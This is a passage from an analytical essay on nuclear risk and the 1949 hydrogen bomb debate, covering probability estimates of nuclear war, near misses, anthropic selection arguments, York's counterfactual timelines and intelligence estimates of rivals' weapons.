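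The world rejected both men's advice and survived, but that does not necessarily prove them wrong. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argues that American leaders were right to reject the plan, even if they did so out of inertia. The essayist replies that winning a lottery does not show that buying the ticket was a good decision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on the Soviet Union in 1947 would have killed 20 million people and removed all risk of a later war between two nuclear powers, and that such a war would have killed 400 million. On a simple count of expected deaths, attacking was better if the later war had more than a 5% chance. A planner who thought the chance was 30% would have favoured the attack, and one who thought it was 1% would have opposed it. The peace since then favours the second planner, but only by the same ratio of 0.71 (70% to 99%).

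An ultimatum looks even better by this calculation, which may explain its appeal to Russell. If Stalin had a 75% chance of giving way, expected deaths fall to 5 million, and the threat is worth making even if the chance of the later war is only 1.25%.

The plan's weak points are in its assumptions, and critics could see most of them in 1947. The same reader of the essay points out that the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institution, in allied countries as well as hostile ones, for as long as the bomb remained dangerous. If the attack removed only half the later risk, the break-even chance would double to 10%. The count also treats a death the planner is certain to cause as no worse than one that might happen anyway, which most people would reject. These objections would be just as strong if a nuclear war had broken out in 1970.

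### Seventy-seven quiet years

So far the arithmetic has treated the whole period as one draw. But the world has faced the risk every year since the Soviet test of 1949, and repeated survival is stronger evidence than a single escape. If the risk of nuclear war is *r* each year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 is

> P(no war in 77 years) = (1 − r)^77

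| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Odds against this risk, compared with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.93 | – |
| 1% | 0.46 | 2 to 1 |
| 3% | 0.10 | 10 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | about 50 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.0003 | about 3,000 to 1 |

The record makes a high annual risk very hard to believe. If the risk had been above 3.8% a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in twenty. The record also counts heavily against some later forecasts. According to Scouras, the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 2007 that a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city had a 20% chance of happening each year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of no attack by 2026 would have been about 1.4%.

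But the record is weak evidence on whether the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or 1%. Survival so far would be only twice as likely at the lower risk. Over the next hundred years, the lower risk implies about a 10% chance of nuclear war and the higher one about 63%.

Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and exaggerated risk therefore leaves out a third possibility, that the risk was serious and the world needed only ordinary luck to avoid war. At an annual risk of 1%, the world had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. Mueller is right about Snow and anyone else who thought war was nearly certain within a decade or two. He is much less clearly right about Rendall (*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, 2022), who thinks the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The record gives Mueller no grounds to dispute Martin Hellman,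 an engineer whose estimate Scouras cites. Hellman put the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to nuclear use at between one and two in a thousand per year.

The absence of a major war also doesn't show why there wasn't one. General Groves predicted in 1945 that American nuclear strength would make peace more likely, and many people think the long peace proved him right. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons had very little to do with it. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Warsaw Pact's documents and concluded that deterrence was irrelevant because Moscow had no wish to start a major war. Peace was very likely under either account, so the fact that it lasted is almost no evidence for one over the other. The documents are better evidence, because plans for an unprovoked invasion would be much more likely to turn up in them if Groves was right. But a government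 that does not want a war can still start one by mistake, so there was some risk even if Mastny is correct.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis alone carried a one-in-three chance of war in 1962, and every other year carried 0.2%. The chance of surviving all 77 years would then be 57%, the same as with a constant risk of about 0.7%. We can't tell from survival alone which history is right, but they suggest different risks for next year. If the risk was concentrated in the crisis, an ordinary year is fairly safe and a crisis is very dangerous.

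Events in one year can also change the risk in the next. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link in 1963, which presumably made later crises less dangerous. New missiles with shorter flight times could have made them more dangerous.

Whether the risk changes over time matters even more for long-run predictions. Rendall argues that nuclear war is inevitable unless something major changes, because any risk that stays above zero will eventually produce the event. If the annual risk stays at 1%, the chance of avoiding war halves every 69 years. But if the risk is 1% now and halves every ten years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening is only about 14%. Rendall would answer, reasonably, that governments have shown little sign of making the changes needed for such a steady fall.

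### How close did the world come?

The 77-year calculation ignores the difference between a quiet year and one in which a war nearly started. Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) describes the two most famous near misses.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Two of its senior officers thought that a war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. A third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced. What we know of the argument comes from crew members' recollections decades later, and they disagree about how close the captain came to giving the order.

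In September 1983, during another tense period, a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was probably a computer fault and did not report it to his superiors as a real attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called this the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war.

People disagree about whether these incidents ended safely through luck. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy, said that "plain dumb luck" had got the world through the Cuban crisis. Nautilus magazine offers a more hopeful view, pointing out that whenever somebody had the chance to launch, somebody held back, which suggests that people are more cautious with millions of lives than deterrence theory assumes.

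Suppose a reader of the Petrov story compares two descriptions of the Soviet warning system. In the first, the system was fragile, with a 60% chance of producing a serious false alarm during the 1980s and a 10% chance that such an alarm would lead to a launch. In the second, the system was robust, and those chances were 20% and 0.1%.

- If she had never heard of the alarm, the whole story is news. Its probability is 0.6 × 0.9 if the system was fragile and 0.2 × 0.999 if it was robust. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7 in favour of fragility.
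- If she already knew about the alarm and has only now learned that it ended safely, the ratio is 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9. That slightly favours robustness.

Our estimate of the risk should account for both the alarm, which is the main reason some people call the incident frightening, and the ending, which is the main reason others call it reassuring. With these figures, the alarm counts for more. If false alarms had been equally likely in both descriptions, only the ending would count. An incident should therefore raise our estimate to the extent that it reveals an unexpected fault.

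Survival also limits how dangerous the near misses can have been as a group. If there were ten and each had an even chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 1 in 1,024. At 25% each it was about 6%, at 10% about 35%, and at 1% about 90%. Someone who reads about ten near misses and thinks each "could easily have gone either way" has probably overrated the danger in most of them. But a 10% chance of war in each is compatible with the record, and ten such incidents in 77 years would mean an annual risk of about 1.3%.

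How close an incident came to catastrophe depends on what else would have had to happen. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch within minutes. We do not know what they would have done. On the submarine, the officers arguing about the weapon had it on board, so far fewer steps separated a mistaken belief from a nuclear explosion. If the crew's recollections are accurate, the 1962 incident looks like the closer call, although one explosion at sea would not necessarily have led to a general war.

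The people in charge in 1962 also disagreed about the odds. Scouras reports that Kennedy told an aide soon afterwards that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk 26 years later at up to one in a hundred. When they gave these estimates, neither man knew how close the submarine had come to firing. Scouras thinks the incident could support either figure, depending on how one interprets it.

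Engineers would ordinarily settle such a question by counting failures, but here there have been none. Rendall compares nuclear peace to a safe flight. The pilot's skill and the aircraft's design deserve most of the credit, but planes do occasionally crash, so every safe landing also owes something to luck. An airline knows how much because it has millions of flights to learn from. Governments have only a handful of crises, each different from the last, and they may well treat those that ended safely as successes, as the managers in Dillon and Tinsley's study did.

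### The disasters that nobody would be here to record

There may be a deeper problem with using survival as evidence, because everyone who looks back on a dangerous period has survived it. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* defines an *observation selection effect* as a correlation between some property of a thing and an observer being there to see it. For example, all of a person's ancestors lived long enough to have children, but this does not show that people in the past rarely died young.

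Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect leads survivors to underestimate the risks that could have killed them. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, though they list nuclear war among the threats to humanity's survival. In their example, a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving if it happened.

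1. On 500 planets the catastrophe never happens, and people survive on all of them.
2. On the other 500 it does happen, and people survive on 50.
3. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have a catastrophe in their past. That is one in eleven, or about 9%.

In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is

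> PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

So survivors who estimate the risk from how often catastrophes appear in their planets' histories would put it at 9%, when the true figure was 50%. The less survivable the catastrophe, the larger the error. If nobody could survive it, no surviving planet would have one in its history, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record of such events.

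Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the observed frequency of past catastrophes is a good guide to their risk. Thomas accepts that if a planet's risk were known to be 50%, its survivors would see too few catastrophes. But people who study the past do not know the risk, and their survival is evidence that it was low. Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the distortion.

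The same figures can show the cancellation. Suppose a planet's inhabitants look back over eleven equal periods and find one catastrophe, which they survived. They want to know whether the risk of catastrophe was 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period, and they know that the chance of surviving each catastrophe is 10%.

- Surviving eleven periods at all is about 281 times as probable at the lower risk.
- Among people who do survive, finding exactly one catastrophe in the record is about 3.9 times as probable at the *higher* risk. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
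- Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

The inhabitants would get the same 72 to 1 if they ignored selection and treated the periods like eleven tosses of a coin that landed heads once. Thomas says people who stop at the second step neglect the base rate. They are like a doctor who focuses on a striking test result and forgets how rare the disease is.

Thomas uses two characters to explain why the observer's own survival makes no difference. Jack lives on Earth and could never have discovered a fatal eruption in its past, because he would not have been born. Jill lives on Mars, has studied the Earth's history, and could have discovered one. Jill can clearly count the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. But she and Jack know the same facts about the Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why they should reach different conclusions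 just because Jill could have had different evidence.

His example of a fishing net shows where the two sides disagree. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than that. Normally she can't learn anything about small fish from this, because the size of the holes has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond. But if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond had no small ones. Ćirković and colleagues in effect treat our existence like the ordinary net, as a fixed fact about how we collect data, whereas Thomas treats it like the designed one, because a dangerous planet is less likely than a safe one to have anybody on it after a long time.

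Philosophers still disagree about one step, as Thomas admits. If people should match their beliefs to the known chances *before* they know who they are, then finding out which person one is becomes evidence for a world with fewer people in it, and the cancellation may fail. Thomas prefers to match beliefs to chances in ordinary situations and not worry about what someone who had forgotten her identity ought to think. That seems sensible, since otherwise a person tossing a coin would have to consider how the result might affect the number of people who will ever live.

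Ćirković and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that does not depend on our having survived, such as telescope counts of asteroids. This advice holds even if Thomas's objection is correct, because the record of rare disasters is short and other evidence is useful anyway. For nuclear weapons, the nearest equivalent would be military archives, which may show how often warning systems failed and what officers did next.

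The disagreement matters much less for nuclear war than for a vast asteroid, because most people who might now be discussing a nuclear war could have survived one. Scouras says there is no credible scenario in which nuclear war kills everybody. If an observer had a 90% chance of surviving, Ćirković and colleagues' own formula gives an error of at most a factor of 1.11, whatever the risk of war. Even at 50%, the factor could not exceed 2, so an estimate of 1% a year might have to rise to 2%, which is well within the existing disagreement among experts.

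*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* also uses the selection argument, saying that if rejecting von Neumann's plan had been a mistake, "we wouldn't be here arguing about it". But a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many people alive to argue about it, and some of them would have written histories crediting Snow with predicting it.

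## Can historians settle who was right? The hydrogen bomb debate

Historians know how an old dispute ended, and they can also read papers that the public never saw at the time. The American debate of 1949 and 1950 over the hydrogen bomb is a good test of how much this helps. Both sides wrote down their reasons in secret, most of the important papers are now public, and the physicist Herbert York worked out in detail what might have happened if the losing side had won.

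### What the committee advised

Most American atomic scientists estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. But when it tested one in August 1949, nearly everyone in Washington reacted as if it were a great surprise, York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), because many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. Most proposed responses were to make more or better atomic bombs, but one was to build a hydrogen bomb, then often called the Super.

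An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to heat a light fuel, such as deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding more of it, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limits the size of the explosion. Scientists expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb.

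The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for their opinion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met in late October and reported on the 30th.

They all wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its fission more efficient. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. They all hoped the world could avoid it, and thought an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They also thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

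The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. In their annex they wrote that it "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

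The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they linked the American commitment to the Soviet response and suggested inviting all nations to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test without sending inspectors.

As with the Franck Report, these claims need separate judgments. The five-year forecast came true, since the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb three years later. But Bethe (1989) explains in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, that the design everyone had in mind in 1949 did not work. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague found that earlier calculations by Edward Teller's group were wrong, and that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form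 of hydrogen. Ulam and Teller found a quite different design in early 1951, which Bethe thought about as surprising as the discovery of fission. So the committee's forecast was correct partly by luck, and its technical doubts were better founded than its members knew.

### The case for the bomb

On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had called for an intensive effort as "the way to stay ahead". Teller warned his colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, the American position would be hopeless. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead.

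*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports why Lawrence and Alvarez suspected that the Soviet Union was working on the Super. They argued that it had a leading expert on light elements, and that it had every incentive to concentrate on the Super because it would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs. Both points made a Soviet programme more likely, but neither showed how far it had got. The Soviets did start a programme in 1949 or earlier, according to a note that York added to Bethe's essay in 1988. Lawrence and Alvarez were therefore right to suspect one, but nothing they knew showed that it was ahead.

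Supporters also answered the moral objection. McMahon asked why it should matter to the dead whether fifty atomic bombs or one hydrogen bomb had killed them. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee's majority, asked in return why anyone would make a bad situation worse. The chemist Harold Urey supported the bomb reluctantly, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes him as saying that to lose the arms race intentionally "will be to lose our liberties".

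President Truman asked three senior officials for advice, and they brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950. According to McGeorge Bundy's 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build it.

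These were the main tests that followed:

- On 1 November 1952 the Americans exploded "Mike", a device that released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons).
- On 12 August 1953 the Soviets exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It released a few hundred kilotons, probably less than the largest American fission bomb, which had released 500 in November 1952.
- On 1 March 1954 the Americans exploded "Bravo", which released 15 megatons and which they could easily adapt for aircraft.
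- On 22 November 1955 the Soviets exploded their first bomb of the same general type, which released a few megatons.

Strauss counted the bomb of August 1953 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. That made the American lead less than ten months, and he concluded that Truman had acted just in time. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares bombs of corresponding design and puts the lead at three years. Both sides can agree on every date and still disagree about how close the race was, because they mean different things by "hydrogen bomb".

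### A clearance lost and restored

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing into his loyalty and reliability. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The chairman of the hearing board called that charge irrelevant. But according to Bundy, the chairman also thought that anyone advising on such matters should be convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces.

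In December 2022 the American energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. She said that the commission had used a "flawed process" that broke its own rules, and that more evidence had emerged of its bias and of Oppenheimer's loyalty. A reader could easily take the Associated Press headline, *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* (2022), to mean that he had been right about the bomb.

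The annulment is not evidence about whether Oppenheimer's advice was good. If a court reinstates a surgeon because she was not allowed to see the evidence at her dismissal hearing, its ruling doesn't show whether the new operation she opposed was dangerous. Likewise, the commission was just as likely to break its own rules whether Oppenheimer's advice was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For the same reason, the loss of his clearance in 1954 was not evidence that his advice had been bad.

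The praise that followed does not add much either. According to DT Next, the historians who welcomed the annulment had long lobbied for it.

### York's alternative worlds

To judge the advice itself, we need to know what would have happened if Truman had taken it. York knew the technology well because he had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. His test of the committee's advice has six steps.

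1. Truman accepts the advice in January 1950. The United States does not develop the Super, but it makes more and better atomic bombs and continues with the booster. The Soviets ignore the American example and carry on.
2. The Americans test their 500-kiloton fission bomb by November 1952. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 therefore only draws level with it.
3. American scientists recognise at once that the Soviet bomb was partly thermonuclear, and the government starts a crash programme, with wider support than the real one had in 1950.
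4. The real programme took about 32 months from Truman's order of March 1950 to the Mike test. At the same pace, the new one produces a test in April 1956. It could come as early as September 1955, because by 1953 the Americans have better computers, more theory and the results of a booster test.
5. The Soviets test their own superbomb either when they really did or some years later.
6. It takes several years to go from a first test to a large stock of weapons. A few months' lead in testing therefore matters less than the capacity to produce bombs, and the United States had more of it.

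| First test | Actual world | "Most probable" alternative | "Worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, the Americans still win the race by a year or more. In the worst plausible one, their test comes between two months before and five months after the Soviet test. York concludes that the nuclear balance would have held in both cases, and that the common belief that the committee's advice would have led to disaster is "almost surely wrong".

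He also considered a happier outcome, in which a delay lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power and they agreed to stop the bomb. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought it would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

York's argument depends on several assumptions.

- **Soviet timing.** York assumes that the Soviets would not have tested a superbomb before November 1955 if the Americans had held back. This is reasonable, because in the real world they had the strongest possible reason to hurry.
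- **Learning from the American test.** The long Soviet delay in the most probable alternative depends on how much the Soviets really learned from Mike. York thought that the explosion showed them a better design existed, and that its fallout may well have given them clues to it. If they in fact worked out the design without this help, the most probable alternative becomes much more like the worst plausible one.
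- **American invention.** The Americans must find the successful design at least as quickly after August 1953 as they did after Truman's order.
- **American production.** The United States must be able to build the new weapons faster than the Soviet Union.

Bethe's essay gives reasons both to accept and to doubt the assumption about invention. Ulam found his part of the new idea while studying fission weapons, and the committee wanted that work to continue. But Bethe believed that Teller found the other part because he was desperate after a year in which his old design had failed. If nobody had seriously tried that design before 1953, the Americans might have spent the first year of the new programme discovering that it did not work. Bethe called such inventions miracles and said it would be folly to count on them.

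York also argued that the stock of fission bombs would have protected the United States even if the Soviets had won the race. In the worst case, he needs four things to be true: no earlier Soviet test, a prompt American response, a quick invention and superior production. If a reader gives each a 90% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. But if she also thinks the existing stock had an 80% chance of being enough alone, the chance that the country would have been safe rises to 93%. Her answer then depends much more on what deters an attack than on the dates of the tests.

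Truman also had access to the argument about the existing stock, because the committee had made it in its report. But he could not have used York's dates, because nobody in January 1950 could know that the Soviets would need almost six years. York's timetable supports the advice only in hindsight, so it cannot show that Truman was careless to reject it.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas were the basis for both Soviet bombs, later became a famous critic of the Soviet government. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. *Sakharov's H-bomb* reports that he also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's suggestion of an agreement.

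Sakharov's view hardly weakens York's two alternatives, since York already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead. It counts much more heavily against the majority's hope that others would follow the American example. Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer telling him over lunch, during the October meeting, that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, but not otherwise. The evidence that Soviet work began in 1949 or earlier also counts against Oppenheimer's prediction, because Truman's 1950 decision cannot have caused a programme already under way, though it could have sped it up.

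Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but he did not make Stalin's decisions, and he was writing decades later. Suppose a historian gives Stalin a 20% chance of accepting a ban on hydrogen bombs. She thinks Sakharov would be 90% likely to dismiss the idea if Stalin would have refused, and 50% likely to dismiss it if Stalin would have accepted. Sakharov's dismissal should then lower her estimate from 20% to about 12%. A record of Stalin discussing such an offer could change it far more.

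Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it failed politically. He wrote that a president who gave up the bomb could not have escaped the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. In his alternative scenarios, York estimated when each country would have tested its bombs but did not consider what frightened voters and a hostile Congress might have done to American policy in 1953.

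Bundy thought that Truman decided correctly given the choice his advisers presented, but he faulted the advisers for leaving out a third option, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither side could be sure of having a working bomb without a test. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from a distance, so a ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil. It would also have allowed theoretical research to continue. But the ban had to come before the first test to keep the weapon from coming into existence.

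Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this. Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to explain their idea further, and no evidence that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, ever studied it. Bethe, who also favoured the idea, thought the Soviets might well have refused. But he argued that a refusal would have given the United States useful propaganda and persuaded more American scientists to work on the bomb. If he was right, the offer was worth making even at a 12% chance of success.

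Bundy's main claim was that the American government never explored the possibility of a ban. He was careful not to claim that Stalin would have agreed to one, or that the world would have been safer if he had. Historians can check the main claim in the archives without knowing what Stalin would have done, so they are much more likely to settle it than the question of whether a ban would have worked.

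### Who were the dissenters?

Galison and Bernstein show how often the leading scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb. They argue that the popular story of two camps, one led by Oppenheimer and the other by Teller, relies too heavily on the transcripts of the 1954 hearing.

| Scientist | During the war | Autumn 1945 | 1947 to summer 1949 | Late October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
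| Oppenheimer | for | against | for, at low priority | against |
| Fermi | for | against | for | against, unless the Soviets went ahead |
| Lawrence | for | against | little involved | for |
| Teller | for | for | for | for |

Arthur Compton changed his mind just as completely. In September 1945 he wrote on behalf of the government's scientific panel that its members would rather lose a war than win it with a hydrogen bomb. Two or three years later, he thought the United States should have it first. Galison and Bernstein connect most of these changes to the destruction of Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control, and the Soviet test.

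Some positions changed within days. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the statement that the weapon should never be produced. Bundy suspects that disgust at the lobbying by Lawrence, Teller and Strauss had pushed him into a more extreme position.

After the new design appeared in 1951, Fermi, Rabi and Bethe all worked on the bomb at least part of the time. Bethe had started in the summer of 1950, hoping to prove that it was impossible. He cites testimony that the committee would never have opposed the bomb if its members had known of this design in 1949. This makes it harder to say what the members were right or wrong about. Their moral objection applied to any bomb of that size, but their willingness to set that objection aside suggests that the technical objection had mattered a great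 deal to at least some of them.

The question of whether Oppenheimer was right about the hydrogen bomb is therefore incomplete, because he gave different advice in 1944, 1945, 1948 and 1949. A biographer who already admires him can quote his 1949 warning, and one who does not can quote his 1944 recommendation. It is fairer to choose a particular piece of advice, with its date, before deciding whose reputation it should affect.

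### Why the verdicts keep changing

New documents change some verdicts for good reasons. Critics had long suggested that Oppenheimer's committee exaggerated the technical difficulties to support its moral case. The government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974, and readers could then see that the committee had given the bomb a better than even chance. Soviet evidence took longer to reach historians. David Holloway recalls in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that he could not question people such as Sakharov or visit the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos until the late 1980s.

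Documents also correct the memories of well-informed people. York wrote in his 1975 article, as Bundy did in his essay, that most of the atomic energy commissioners opposed the Super. In the National Security Archive's later *Interview with Herbert York*, he says that most of the commissioners favoured it. He also says that the whole advisory committee wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets, when in fact only Fermi and Rabi had proposed one. If the papers had stayed secret, a historian might reasonably have trusted York's memory on both points.

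Verdicts can also change because people care about different things. An essay excerpted in History News Network's *History and Military Policy* compares two judgments of American policy in Korea in 1950. Ernest May, writing in 1973 as the United States left Vietnam in defeat, thought it had been wrong to fight in Korea at all. Two scholars writing in 2021 thought the mistake was leaving too few troops there to deter the invasion. Each may have been partly right, but the defeat in Vietnam probably made May more interested in whether to fight than in how to deter.

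What people think of someone's character can also influence how they judge his advice. Rotblat (2002), in *Dr Strangelove vs St Sakharov*, praised Sakharov for putting human values first, unlike Teller. That may be a fair comparison of the two men, but Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and his view on whether an agreement with Stalin was possible was closer to Teller's than to Fermi and Rabi's.

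The verdict also depends on which alternative a historian compares with the majority's advice. The committee's majority wanted to renounce the bomb completely. Bundy's test ban would have allowed research to continue. Bethe suggested a third course, in which Los Alamos would do more theoretical work but not yet build anything. A historian could reasonably think the majority's advice was better than a crash programme but worse than a test ban. If she says only that the committee "was right", readers cannot tell which comparison she means.

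Levine (2015), in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*, discusses claims that the superpowers could have reduced their arsenals earlier. He doubts the common assumption that one part of a complex system can change while everything else stays the same. He thinks historians should weigh the chance of a better outcome against the chance of a worse one, including a Soviet victory or mutual destruction.

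York did part of this by including a worst case and by letting the Americans react to the Soviet test of 1953, but he kept almost everything outside the laboratories the same. For a fuller test, a historian would also ask whether Stalin would have acted more boldly in Europe if he had known that the Americans had renounced the bomb, or whether American generals would have demanded far more atomic bombs instead. These questions are harder to answer than questions about test dates. A historian who leaves them out should draw a narrower conclusion, for example that the United States would probably have kept its *technical* position if it had followed the committee's advice.

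### The right side of history

People who urge others to be "on the right side of history" are asking them to support the view that later generations will hold. This advice is hard to follow in a technology race because nobody knows what later generations will think. Someone who predicts that they will condemn the race because it is dangerous must already have reasons to think it dangerous, and the prediction adds nothing to those reasons, even if they are good. Teller's supporters could just as easily have predicted that later generations would never forgive scientists who left their country defenceless.

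Which generation's verdict should count is also unclear. An American in 1949 who wanted to be on the right side of history would have found Oppenheimer's side officially disgraced in 1954 and widely admired by 2022, though what Truman could have known in January 1950 was the same in both years. If the Soviet Union had tested a superbomb first and used it to threaten Western Europe, the later verdict would have been different, and it might have been just as unfair to one side.

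The phrase has a more sensible use. An official under pressure from colleagues can ask how her decision would look to an informed person with no stake in it. This may help her notice that she is agreeing with a general because he is impressive, or opposing a weapon because she dislikes the people who want it. But she has to imagine this person, because real posterity may be neither fair nor well informed.

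A later consensus is useful evidence when it rests on facts that the people in the original debate did not have. The three-year gap between comparable American and Soviet bombs is a good example. Strauss could not see inside the Soviet programme, but later historians could read Sakharov's account of how he and his colleagues designed both Soviet bombs. Historians can accept the gap whether they admire Teller or Oppenheimer.

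A consensus is also weaker evidence if the people who share it did not reach their views independently, or would have held the same views had the facts been different. Suppose most historians now think the committee's advice was sound. If it was sound, the chance of such a consensus might be 70%. If it was unsound, the chance might still be 50%, because many historians sympathise with Oppenheimer over the hearing and have read the same few books about him. The likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the advice was sound would move to about 58%.

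York's verdict deserves some weight because, as a former director of Livermore, he had reasons to defend the bomb. But by the time he wrote, he had come to favour an end to nuclear testing, so his view that the world could have managed without the Mike test is unsurprising. His chronology is stronger evidence, because a reader who disagrees with him about test bans can still check the dates.

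## How reliable have warnings of falling behind been?

Lawrence and Alvarez were right in 1949 that a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme existed, but they had no evidence that it was ahead. Warnings like theirs start races, so they deserve the same scrutiny as warnings against racing. That means asking what people claimed, what evidence they had, what later turned up, and how long the correction took. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a rival who is catching up.

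### The German bomb

The refugee physicists' fear of a German bomb rested mainly on the German discovery of fission. Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941, eight months before Germany decided against one. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons for the German decision. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms factories needed the raw materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that the reaction would set fire to the atmosphere.

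The Manhattan Project therefore did most of its work after its supposed rival had dropped out. In the autumn of 1944, more than two years after the German decision, at least one scientist at Los Alamos heard that there was no German bomb programme. Some confusion lasted until at least 2005, when Steury wrote in passing in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg "had been on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. But the German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942.

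### Hundreds of bombers and missiles

In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Part of the evidence came from an air show near Moscow in July 1955, where, by the usual account, the same few aircraft flew past the foreign guests more than once. *Are you really in a race?* compares the American fleet of over 2,500 bombers with the Soviets' new M-4, of which it says they had only 30 in 1956 and built 93 in all. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts every American bomber but only one Soviet type, but the estimates were still far too high. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped correct them within a couple of years.

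The missile gap scare lasted longer. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a warhead from one continent to another, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence said the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

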